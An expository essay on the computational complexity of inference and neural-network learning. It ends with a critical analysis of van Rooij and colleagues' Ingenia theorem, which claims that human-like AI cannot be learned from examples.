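Such results led van Rooij to propose that human abilities need only be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. *Tractability and the computational mind* reports several cases where the evidence fits this weaker thesis but not the requirement of polynomial time. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (Besold and Robere, 2013) extends the idea to general AI.

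It is not always obvious which parameter makes a problem intractable. Van de Pol and colleagues modelled reasoning about other minds in logic and proved it PSPACE-complete. They found that limiting the depth of nesting (thoughts about thoughts about thoughts) does not make it tractable, although people find such nesting hard to follow and their performance drops markedly at the fourth level.

Low treewidth is a real restriction. If each variable depends on its neighbours in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, like the pixels of an image, the treewidth is about 1,000 and exact inference is infeasible. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. This hypothesis, which is stronger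 than P ≠ NP, states that solving SAT formulas with n variables and three variables per clause takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some c above 1. The result does not rule out that some other special structure makes a particular class of networks easy.

Inference can also be easier when the probabilities are not extreme. The hardness proofs use tables containing zeros and ones to make the network behave like a logic circuit. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their earlier hardness result depends on allowing probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They found a fast randomised algorithm for networks without such extremes. The algorithm relies on a limit to how much the probability of any one value can vary with its parents, measured as a ratio. If an alarm goes off with probability 0.3 during a burglary and 0.1 otherwise,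 the ratio is 3, whereas for an "and" node it is infinite.

Huggins attributes the difficulty of inference to near-certainty. That is mostly right, but many uncertain observations can together amount to a near-certain one. The algorithm weights each simulated run by how well it fits the observations. If one observation can make the weights differ by a factor of 3, five can make them differ by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and 50 by a factor of about 7 × 10²³. With 50 observations, a few rare runs may outweigh all the others, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few observations.

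### Typical cases and good-enough answers

Many systems solve instances of NP-hard problems every day because those instances are not the worst ones. A 5G phone receives data as noisy signals and has to infer which bits the transmitter sent. Finding the most likely message is NP-hard for arbitrary error-correcting codes. The phone uses an approximate inference algorithm that passes probabilities between neighbouring variables, on blocks of up to 8,448 data bits. It nearly always succeeds, because engineers chose a code for which typical noise is easy to correct. When it fails, a checksum usually reveals the error and the phone requests the data again.

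Sometimes people can even find an exact answer. In 2025 William Cook and colleagues found a 178-day walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that no tour is shorter. The number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits. This result is consistent with the hardness of the travelling salesperson problem, since the same program might fail on other sets of 81,998 places.

This approach therefore gives no guarantee for the next case, and its success depends on where the cases come from. Cryptographers deliberately produce instances that are hard on average. Nobody has shown that everyday problems are easy on average, though people's ability to cope with them is some evidence that many are easy.

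Another way to avoid intractability is to accept worse answers. Suppose a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. But the robot can put every block that is in the way or out of place on the table, then build the new stacks from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, and every block it moves would have to move at least once in any plan, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. Kwisthout and colleagues' examples show, however, that a good-enough approximation to the most probable explanation can be as hard to find as the most probable explanation itself.

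Restricting the task can also make a model tractable. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of a foraging model in which the animal considers at most five sites. The animal may then miss the best combination, and the model predicts that its performance will break down when more than five sites matter.

Language models plan without any guarantee of this kind. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-established planning program. GPT-5 solved fewer when they replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary symbols. Its success therefore depended partly on familiar wording, which helps only in familiar domains.

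### Networks trained to do inference

Amortised inference does most of the work in advance. It relies on the fact that simulating causes and effects is often easy when reasoning backwards from effects to causes is hard. For the medical example, a computer could draw a random combination of diseases for an imaginary patient, then draw the symptoms that those diseases produce. After repeating this millions of times, developers train a neural network to predict the diseases, θ, from the symptoms, x. Training minimises the average of

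−ln q(θ | x),

where q is the probability that the network assigns to the true diseases. The average is lowest when q equals the correct conditional probability for every x, so a perfectly trained network would do exact inference. For each new patient, it needs only one pass. If an ordinary calculation takes an hour and training takes 1,000 hours, training pays for itself after about 1,000 patients.

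Astronomers use this method to locate merging neutron stars from gravitational waves. They need the location quickly so that telescopes can observe the light from the collision, but a conventional analysis can take hours or days. In March 2025 Maximilian Dax and colleagues published a network-based system that does a complete analysis in one second. It locates the source about 30% more precisely than earlier fast methods, which used cruder approximations.

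TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in January 2025, applies amortised inference to tables of data. They trained it on millions of artificial datasets so that it could predict missing entries in a new table without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

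A trained network of manageable size cannot do inference accurately on all inputs unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. If networks of polynomial size could solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, a large family of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would collapse into one of its lower levels. Chain of thought lets a language model take more steps than a single pass allows, but a polynomial number of extra steps would not remove this limit. The network's errors may also be hard to spot, and they are more likely when real cases differ from the simulated ones used in training.

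In some applications users can check the results. With Dax and colleagues' approach, they can compare the network's probabilities for a sample of possible sources with those the physical model implies, and correct moderate errors by reweighting the sample. If the network has missed a possibility entirely, the sample may not contain it and the check can fail. Amortisation also moves most of the computation from use to training, so it helps only if training can find a suitable network.

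## How hard it is to train a neural network

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that training even a tiny neural network can be intractable. Large networks are often easier to train than small ones, so this doesn't necessarily mean that training AI systems with billions of parameters is intractable. The implications for general AI depend on which task the theorems show to be hard.

### A network with three neurons

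Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n yes-or-no inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold, where the weights and threshold are adjustable. They proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds give the correct answer for every example in a given list is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

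Their reduction starts from a puzzle called set splitting, which is to divide some elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose the elements are a, b and c, and the listed subsets are {a, b} and {b, c}. With one input per element, the puzzle becomes six training examples:

- The answer is "no" for 100, 010 and 001, which stand for the single elements.
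- The answer is "yes" for 000, and for 110 and 011, which stand for the listed subsets.

The proof first assumes that the output neuron outputs "yes" exactly when both hidden neurons do. Both must then accept every "yes" example, and at least one must reject each "no" example. Each element goes in the group of a hidden neuron that rejects its "no" example. A neuron that accepts 000 but rejects both 100 and 010 must also reject 110, because it adds the weights of its active inputs. But 110 is a "yes" example, so a and b cannot be in the same group, and neither can b and c. Weights that fit the examples therefore solve the puzzle, and any solution also provides suitable weights. Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples to force the output neuron to behave as assumed.

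If P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a fast method that finds perfect weights for this network on every dataset where they exist. Training may still be easy on a given dataset or with a different network. Blum and Rivest describe a variant of their network that is also NP-complete to train. But a single neuron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any dataset that the variant can, and standard methods find that neuron's weights in polynomial time.

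Fitting the data is easy with enough neurons. We can give each "yes" example its own hidden neuron that responds only to that example, and have the output neuron output "yes" whenever any hidden neuron responds. This network has memorised its examples and is useless on new ones, so the more important question is how hard it is to find a network that predicts well.

In *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, Abrahamsen and colleagues proved a stronger result: deciding whether any weights bring a network's total error below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP. But here too, developers don't need the best possible weights for a given network, only weights that work well.

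### Proper and improper learning

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, found a learning problem that is intractable but becomes easy if the learner may express its answer differently. They considered DNF formulas, which join terms with "or". Each term joins simple conditions with "and", as in the three-term formula "(a and b) or (c and d) or e".

Learning a three-term DNF formula is hard if the answer must also be a three-term DNF formula, because the learner could then be used to colour graphs. Colouring the points of a graph red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour is NP-hard. The graph can be turned into a set of examples with one input for each point. Each point gives a positive example in which only its own input is 0, and each line gives a negative example in which only the inputs of its two ends are 0.

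If the graph has a valid colouring, the red term can require a 1 at every point that is not red, and the green and blue terms can follow the same rule. Each positive example then satisfies the term for its point's colour. No negative example satisfies any term, because the two ends of its line have different colours. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples yields a valid colouring. So no polynomial-time learner can succeed on every distribution, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems quickly.

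However, we can rewrite any three-term DNF formula as a 3-CNF formula, which joins clauses with "and", where each clause joins at most three conditions with "or". The formula above becomes

(a or c or e) and (a or d or e) and (b or c or e) and (b or d or e).

Each clause takes one condition from each term. With 100 variables, only about 1.3 million clauses are possible, so a learner can start with all of them and delete every clause that some positive example violates. It never deletes a clause of the true formula, and with enough examples the remaining clauses predict well.

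In proper learning, the answer must have the same form as the rule that produced the data, while improper learning allows any rule that a computer can apply quickly. Improper learning can need more data. For 100 variables, an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, the PAC bound is about 33,000 examples if the answer is a three-term DNF formula and about 92 million if it is a 3-CNF formula. But the 3-CNF learner runs in polynomial time.

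Allowing the learner to give its answer in a slightly richer form may not be enough to make learning easy. Pitt and Valiant proved that ten-term DNF formulas are still hard to learn if the answer may have up to 17 terms. But Blum and Rivest's theorem and the graph-colouring argument both concern proper learning, whereas AI developers may use any network or other program that works.

### Functions that no efficient method can learn

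A proof that improper learning is hard has to rule out every possible form of answer. Theorists have struggled to do this by reduction from NP-hard problems, although a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara comes close. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains, theorists usually rely on cryptography instead, which requires the stronger assumption that some problems are hard on average.

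*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) develops Valiant's earlier point about ciphers by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, but only she has the key to decrypt them. Eve, the eavesdropper, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each coded message paired with its original is an example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from examples, she could read Alice's messages.

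In the RSA cipher, Alice picks two prime numbers and publishes their product N and an exponent e. With the primes 3 and 11, N = 33, and she can choose e = 3. To encrypt the message 4, a sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 31, is the encrypted message. Because Alice knows the primes, she can work out the decrypting exponent, 7. She then divides 31⁷ by 33, and the remainder is the original message, 4. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to decrypt messages without the key. Even a method that guessed the last binary digit of messages slightly better than chance could be used to recover them in full.

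The decryption function is quick to compute with the key, and Kearns and Valiant made it simpler still by including the repeated squares of the coded message in each example. A very shallow circuit then only has to multiply the right powers together. To compute 31⁷, for example, it multiplies 31, 31² and 31⁴. If RSA is secure, no efficient method can learn all Boolean formulas, all finite automata, or all threshold circuits of some fixed depth. Threshold circuits are a simple kind of neural network.

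The assumption could be false. A large quantum computer would break RSA, and researchers refuted other long-standing hardness conjectures in 2026. But the argument works with any secure public-key cipher, not just RSA.

It is less clear how much this matters for general AI. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) points out that such proofs work by embedding a hard problem in the distribution of the data. Unlike RSA, most of what an AI has to learn was not designed to hide useful information from an observer. People cannot learn to decrypt RSA from examples either, so a machine could match them without that ability.

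### Parity

Some functions are easy to learn, but not by the methods that developers use to train networks. Parity is the standard example. Someone secretly picks a subset of n input bits, and the label of each example is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and must predict the labels of new inputs.

Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the secret subset. Suppose that n = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. They give

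s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the secret subset consists of bits 1 and 3. In general, n + 10 random examples are enough to identify the subset with over 99.9% probability. Solving the equations takes roughly n³ steps, or a million for 100 bits.

The method fails if some labels are wrong. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parity from such data.

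Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning that tolerates noise of this kind, called statistical queries. The learner cannot see individual examples. It may ask for the average, over the whole distribution, of any function g(x, y) of the input and the label with values between −1 and 1, and it receives an answer within some tolerance τ of the truth. Many standard learning algorithms fit this description, but none of them can learn parity efficiently, even without noise:

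1. Write the labels as +1 and −1. The average of g is then the sum of a part that does not depend on the labels and the correlation between the secret parity and some function h(x) with values between −1 and 1.
2. Any two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. It follows that the squares of h's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1.
3. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with h. For all the others, the part without labels is an acceptable answer. If the learner receives that answer, the query rules out at most 1/τ² parities.

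Finding the right parity can therefore take about τ² · 2ⁿ queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 10²⁴ queries, which would take about 40 million years at a billion queries a second.

### Why gradients carry almost no signal

Gradient descent needs to know how the average error changes with each weight. That is an average over examples, so gradient descent runs into the same difficulty. For the squared error, the labels affect the gradient only through the correlation between the secret parity and the network's sensitivity to each weight. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measure how much the gradient varies from one secret parity to another, and prove that

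variance ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where G² bounds the average squared size of that sensitivity. For 100 bits, the informative part of the gradient is typically about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, times smaller than G. The random error of an average over m examples shrinks only as 1/√m, so detecting the informative part would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

The bound holds for every architecture, so adding neurons or layers does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with 10n hidden neurons, enough to represent any parity of n bits. Training became slower as n grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. Linear algebra can solve the same problem from about 40 examples.

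Parities of a few bits are easier. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that ordinary networks need on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ gradient steps to learn a parity of k bits out of d, and have proved this under some assumptions. For three bits out of 100, that is about 10,000 steps, but for 20 bits it is 10³⁸. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes work by Boaz Barak and colleagues on why training can seem to be failing at first even in the easy cases. The weights on the relevant bits grow gradually while accuracy stays flat for a long time, so flat accuracy does not prove that training has failed.

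*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that statistical-query bounds apply most clearly to gradient descent that averages over the whole distribution and has some added noise. They apply less clearly to stochastic gradient descent, which developers use in practice. This method estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and individual examples contain information that averages hide.

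Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some algorithm learns a task in polynomial time, then stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn it too, with a network of polynomial size. The starting weights do not depend on the function to be learned, and they set the network up to carry out the other algorithm's steps as training proceeds. The result holds even with some noise, but not with large batches, for which parity is a counterexample.

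Nobody trains networks from such contrived starting weights, so the theorem does not explain why ordinary training works. But it means no proof can show that gradient training in general is weaker than other efficient learning methods. A trained system can also use methods other than gradient descent. Given 200 parity examples, a language model that can program could write a short program to solve the equations, although gradient descent on those examples would fail.

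### Shallow networks and natural-looking data

Training can remain hard even when the data looks natural and a small network produced the labels. Daniely and Vardi (2021) showed this in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, assuming that certain simple pseudorandom generators are secure. Such a generator stretches a short secret string into a much longer one that looks random, and computes each output bit from a few bits of the secret string.

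This becomes a learning problem if each example specifies which secret bits to use and its label is the resulting output bit. A learner that predicted new labels better than chance would show that the output is not random. Daniely and Vardi deduce that no efficient method, whatever the form of its answer, can learn all networks with two hidden layers, even if the inputs follow a normal distribution. Networks with one hidden layer are also hard to learn on some distributions, even if the number of hidden neurons grows extremely slowly with the number of inputs.

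Real data usually has more structure than random numbers. Most possible images look like static, and many researchers believe that realistic ones lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that this structure is not enough to make networks learnable, even if the surface is a one-dimensional curve that never bends sharply. A long enough curve can wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, and learning parity on those corners is about as hard as before.

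Kiani and colleagues also proved that learning is easy if the surface has a small fixed number of dimensions and is not too large. A modest number of examples then covers it, and the learner can copy the answer from the nearest one. But Kiani and colleagues estimated that images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, lie on surfaces with between 66 and 120 dimensions, depending on the digit. Covering a 66-dimensional surface with just ten points in each direction would take 10⁶⁶ examples. Networks learn to read digits from a few thousand, so they must be using some further structure in the images or their labels.

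### What makes practical tasks easier

Some early explanations for the success of deep learning concerned the shape of the error as a function of the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it might get stuck in a local minimum, a valley that is not the lowest. Very wide networks largely avoid this. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough, gradient descent brings its error close to zero on almost any training set.

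Low training error does not guarantee accurate predictions on new examples. Such a network would also fit a set of parity examples, yet do no better than chance on new ones. An explanation of learning that applies to every possible function must be incomplete, because it would also apply to functions that gradient descent cannot learn.

In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) make this precise for a simplified type of network that combines its inputs step by step in a tree. These networks can represent parity, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. Yet Furman and colleagues proved that solutions whose weights are as small as possible include no bad local minima. They suggest that the difficulty comes from saddle points, where the slope of the error is zero but some direction eventually leads to lower error. Near one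 half-learned solution for n-bit parity, the error falls no faster than about the (n/2)th power of the distance moved. For 100 bits, a step of 0.1 would lower the error by around 10⁻⁵⁰.

The functions that networks learn well seem to be those where each partial step towards the solution reduces the error. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, on a certain family of distributions, a gradient-based method learns functions that shallow networks cannot represent efficiently. The method trains one layer at a time, and the proof requires the intermediate results to be correlated with the final label. An image classifier may benefit from something similar, since detecting fur or whiskers already helps to recognise a cat. In parity, however, knowing all but one of the secret bits predicts the label no better than knowing none.

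The choice of training data can also supply the missing signal. Suppose every training input for parity contains a single 1. The label then reveals whether that bit is in the secret subset, and a learner that has seen a 1 in every position can predict the labels of all other inputs. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some families of functions are learnable only if the training distribution differs from the test distribution. Distribution shift, which Landgrebe and Smith treat as an obstacle, can therefore help if the training data is well chosen.

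### Learning parity from written-out steps

Another way to supply the signal is to train the learner on intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to determine whether the number of upward slopes in several pictures of lines was odd or even. With enough pictures, a network trained only on the final answers made no progress in 20,000 steps. Training succeeded in 2,500 steps when they also gave the network the direction of each slope.

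*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proved a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose the label is the parity of eight secret bits out of 16. The worked solution gives the parities of four pairs of secret bits, combines these into two parities of four bits, and then combines those into the answer. Each of the seven steps combines only two earlier values, so the gradient carries a strong signal about which two. If training provides the correct intermediate results, the transformer can learn the parity in a single gradient update. Without them, any method that uses approximate gradients can fail for an exponentially long time.

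Worked solutions do not have to be common in the training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the models still performed at chance when they always chose the most likely next symbol. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then quickly raised accuracy to 100%.

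The reason is that the models had already learned both to write out the steps and to guess. When they sampled from their predicted probabilities, a quarter of their answers were long ones that included the steps, and these were correct. The rest were short guesses, and half of those were correct. Rewarding correct answers keeps all the long ones but only half the short ones, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. The share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Even if only one answer in a million included the steps, about 20 rounds would make such answers as common as guesses. The method fails if worked solutions are exponentially rare, because the model then has nothing to learn them from.

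Tsilivis and colleagues note that any efficiently computable yes-or-no function can be learned efficiently from examples that show every step of the computation. This is consistent with the results from cryptography, because only someone with the key could write out the steps of a decryption, and those steps would reveal the key. The steps also have to be reliable. In the setting of *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), training on a parity of k bits works only if the share of corrupted examples is at most proportional to 1/k, so longer chains need cleaner data.

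A model trained this way may later work without the steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports experiments in which a suitable sequence of training distributions made hard parities learnable. A single mixture of examples with answers of different lengths also seems to help.

These results may explain part of the success of language models, because people often write down their reasoning, for example in proofs and textbook solutions. Zhao gives a related explanation for AI's rapid progress in programming. Code provides a signal at every symbol, and a type error points to a specific line, whereas a pass-or-fail test provides only one bit of information.

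But written steps cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody can write down how they recognise a face, yet networks learn to do it from labelled photographs. Theorists have proved that learning is feasible when a task has certain kinds of structure and infeasible when it has none. They have no general way to tell in advance whether gradient descent will learn a practical task, so usually the only way to find out is to train a network and test it.

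## The Ingenia theorem on learning human behaviour from examples

Van Rooij and colleagues believe it is infeasible to learn to behave like a person from examples of what people do. They intend their theorem to cover every learning method, including those not yet invented. They present it through a thought experiment in which a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, tries to build a general AI under ideal conditions.

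### The engineer's task

Ingenia's data consist of pairs (s, b), where s describes a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and the pairs come from a distribution D. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| n | The length of a situation's description in bits, so that there are 2ⁿ possible situations |
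| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| Bₛ | The behaviours that are human-like in situation s, which are never all of B |
| K | The maximum length of the program that Ingenia may produce |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the program must beat chance |
| δ(n) | The minimum probability that the learning method produces such a program |

Given K and a way of sampling from D, Ingenia has to find a program A of at most K bits for which

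Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a random situation from D. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours blindly. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and four of them are human-like in each situation, it is about 0.4%.

Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, each could be one in a million. Ingenia would then need only a method that works once in a million attempts, and the resulting program would need to get only one more situation per million right than blind guessing would.

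The other conditions also make the task easier. Ingenia can draw unbiased samples, the data contain no errors or irrelevant details, and she can use any conceivable learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a computation, so a suitable program exists. They also assume that every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty cannot come from running the finished system. They reason that if this idealised task is infeasible, so is the real one, in which developers train on text from the internet without knowing exactly what situation produced it.

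### Perfect prediction or none

The proof relies on a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. One of two statements is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some program of at most k bits runs in polynomial time and always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of at most k bits, however long it runs, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

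The problem is to determine which statement is true. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the second statement means that no short program beats a coin toss by more than about 10⁻³⁰. Although the two cases are very different, Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling them apart is NP-hard.

Hirahara's reduction makes random choices, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. To call Perfect-vs-Chance intractable, we therefore have to assume that some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and complexity theorists widely believe it.

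The proof uses secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret among several people so that only certain groups can recover it. Suppose that a bank has 20 employees, each with a permanent key of a million random bits. We can make a training example like this:

1. Pick a random secret bit y and split it into 20 shares. An authorised group can work out y by pooling its shares, and the shares of any other group reveal nothing about y.
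2. Encrypt each share with its owner's key. For a one-bit share, select some positions in the key at random, and flip the share if the key has an odd number of 1s in those positions.
3. Let x consist of the selected positions and the encrypted shares, and let y be the label.

A program that contains the keys of an authorised group can decrypt that group's shares and always predict y. If the smallest authorised group has seven members, the program must be about seven million bits long. Random keys cannot be compressed, so a much shorter program cannot contain enough of them and does hardly better than chance. Determining whether a short program can predict y therefore means determining how small an authorised group can be. This is NP-hard, even to approximate, when there are many employees and the authorisation rules are complicated.

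### What if the program can be longer?

Hirahara's second case is a little stronger than the one in Perfect-vs-Chance. It also rules out programs longer than k bits, up to a factor that grows with n but more slowly than any fixed power of n. So the Ingenia theorem would still hold if the engineer could exceed K by that factor.

If the program can be longer than x, it can contain all 20 keys and always predict y, whichever of the two cases is true. Ingenia can find an equivalent program from examples, because each label is the parity of a fixed subset of the bits of x. As Hirahara notes, a rule that fits the data is easy to find with linear algebra. By the PAC bound, about 70 examples for each bit of x are enough for an error rate of 1%. The resulting program needs one bit for each bit of x, plus some short instructions.

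In Hirahara's construction, predicting y is easy, but determining whether a program much shorter than x could do it is hard. The construction is an obstacle for Ingenia only if K is smaller than roughly n, meaning the whole program must be shorter than the description of a single situation.

For AI developers, the model is instead much larger than the description of the situation. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a situation described in a million words of English takes up about 5 × 10⁷ bits. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Ingenia can increase K by buying more memory. But if K increases while n stays the same, the instances used in their proof become easy.

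Hirahara's result lies between proper and improper learning, because the answer can have any form but cannot be much longer than necessary. Researchers suspect that improper learning is NP-hard as well. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, describe an unconditional proof as "currently out of reach", but they prove NP-hardness from two assumptions. One is that programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of equal size a scrambled version came from. The other is that no single proof system for propositional logic has proofs nearly as short as those of every other system. Goldberg and Kabanets also proved NP-hardness for a variant of the problem, with parameters that correspond to improper learning.

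We can avoid the question by relying on cryptography. Kearns and Valiant's argument shows that if secure ciphers exist, no efficient method can learn to predict them, however long its answer is. AI-by-Learning is therefore intractable for arbitrary distributions even with a generous K, although this proof needs a stronger assumption. So the size limit is a repairable weakness in the published proof. A more serious problem is whether the theorem concerns human behaviour at all.

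### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues prove the Ingenia theorem by contradiction. Suppose that M is a polynomial-time method that solves AI-by-Learning. We can then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so the chance level is 1/2.
2. Run M on samples to get a program A. If M exceeds its time limit, stop it and count the run as a failure.
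3. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M finds a better-than-chance program with probability at least δ. With δ = 1/100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If no program of at most k bits beats chance, M cannot return one that does, and the only risk is that a useless program passes its test by luck. With ε at one percentage point, we can test each program on 220,000 fresh samples and require it to be right on at least 50.5% of them. The probability that any of 500 useless programs passes is then below 1%.

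As n grows, δ and ε may shrink like 1/nᵈ, but the numbers of runs and samples needed grow only polynomially. If M runs in polynomial time, so does the whole procedure. But we have assumed that no fast randomised method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so no such M exists.

This reasoning is correct as long as M works on whatever samples it receives. Here the samples are the encrypted shares from Hirahara's construction.

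### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which may look human-like in simple situations or lenient tests. They argue that a decoy's errors cannot be kept small as situations become more complex, and that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations".

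That phrase sounds worse than it is. Descriptions of 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ possible situations, so a system that was wrong in only one in a million would still be wrong in about 10²⁹⁵.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make the more specific claim that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. This is hard to believe. If replies are 100 bits long, or about a dozen characters, and a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings would be sensible replies to a given message, then a blind guess is sensible less than once in 10²⁴ attempts. A language model that replied sensibly to one message in a thousand would do far better than chance, and current models reply sensibly much more often than that.

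The theorem is about what happens as the length n grows, so success at any particular length does not refute it. For the same reason, it cannot show that any particular system fails, which requires testing the system.

They extend the argument to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they consider general enough to pose the same difficulty. They also argue that engineers can't feasibly build a mind piece by piece, because feasibly building and joining all the parts would amount to feasibly building the whole, which would contradict the theorem. Both extensions depend on the theorem being true of human behaviour.

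One of the claims they dispute is that general AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says so must have a tractable procedure that provably finds a human-like program. They are right that nobody has one, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved general AI to be inevitable. But people can have good reason to expect a method to work without proof that it will, as with the decoding algorithm in a 5G phone.

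Van Rooij has since stated the conclusion more strongly. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* warned psychologists about the traps in combining the two fields. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", whatever resources companies use. The theorem does not justify "never", or the earlier "few decades", because it describes how the required resources grow with n but does not estimate what any particular system would need.

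### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and their appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution".

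The difference matters in the second step of the reduction, where M has to learn from encrypted shares. If M is good only at learning human behaviour, it may fail on encrypted shares even when a perfect program exists. The procedure then gives wrong answers, and no contradiction follows. For Hirahara's construction to describe human behaviour, people would have to respond to random-looking strings by decrypting them with enormous keys.

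If D means any distribution that is easy to sample, the proof works, but the name "AI-by-Learning" is misleading. The result is then that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples. Theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that this is true, at least if good ciphers exist. If D means human behaviour, the name fits, but nobody has proved the problem hard. Human behaviour may be an easy case within a hard class, just as 2-SAT is easy although SAT is NP-hard.

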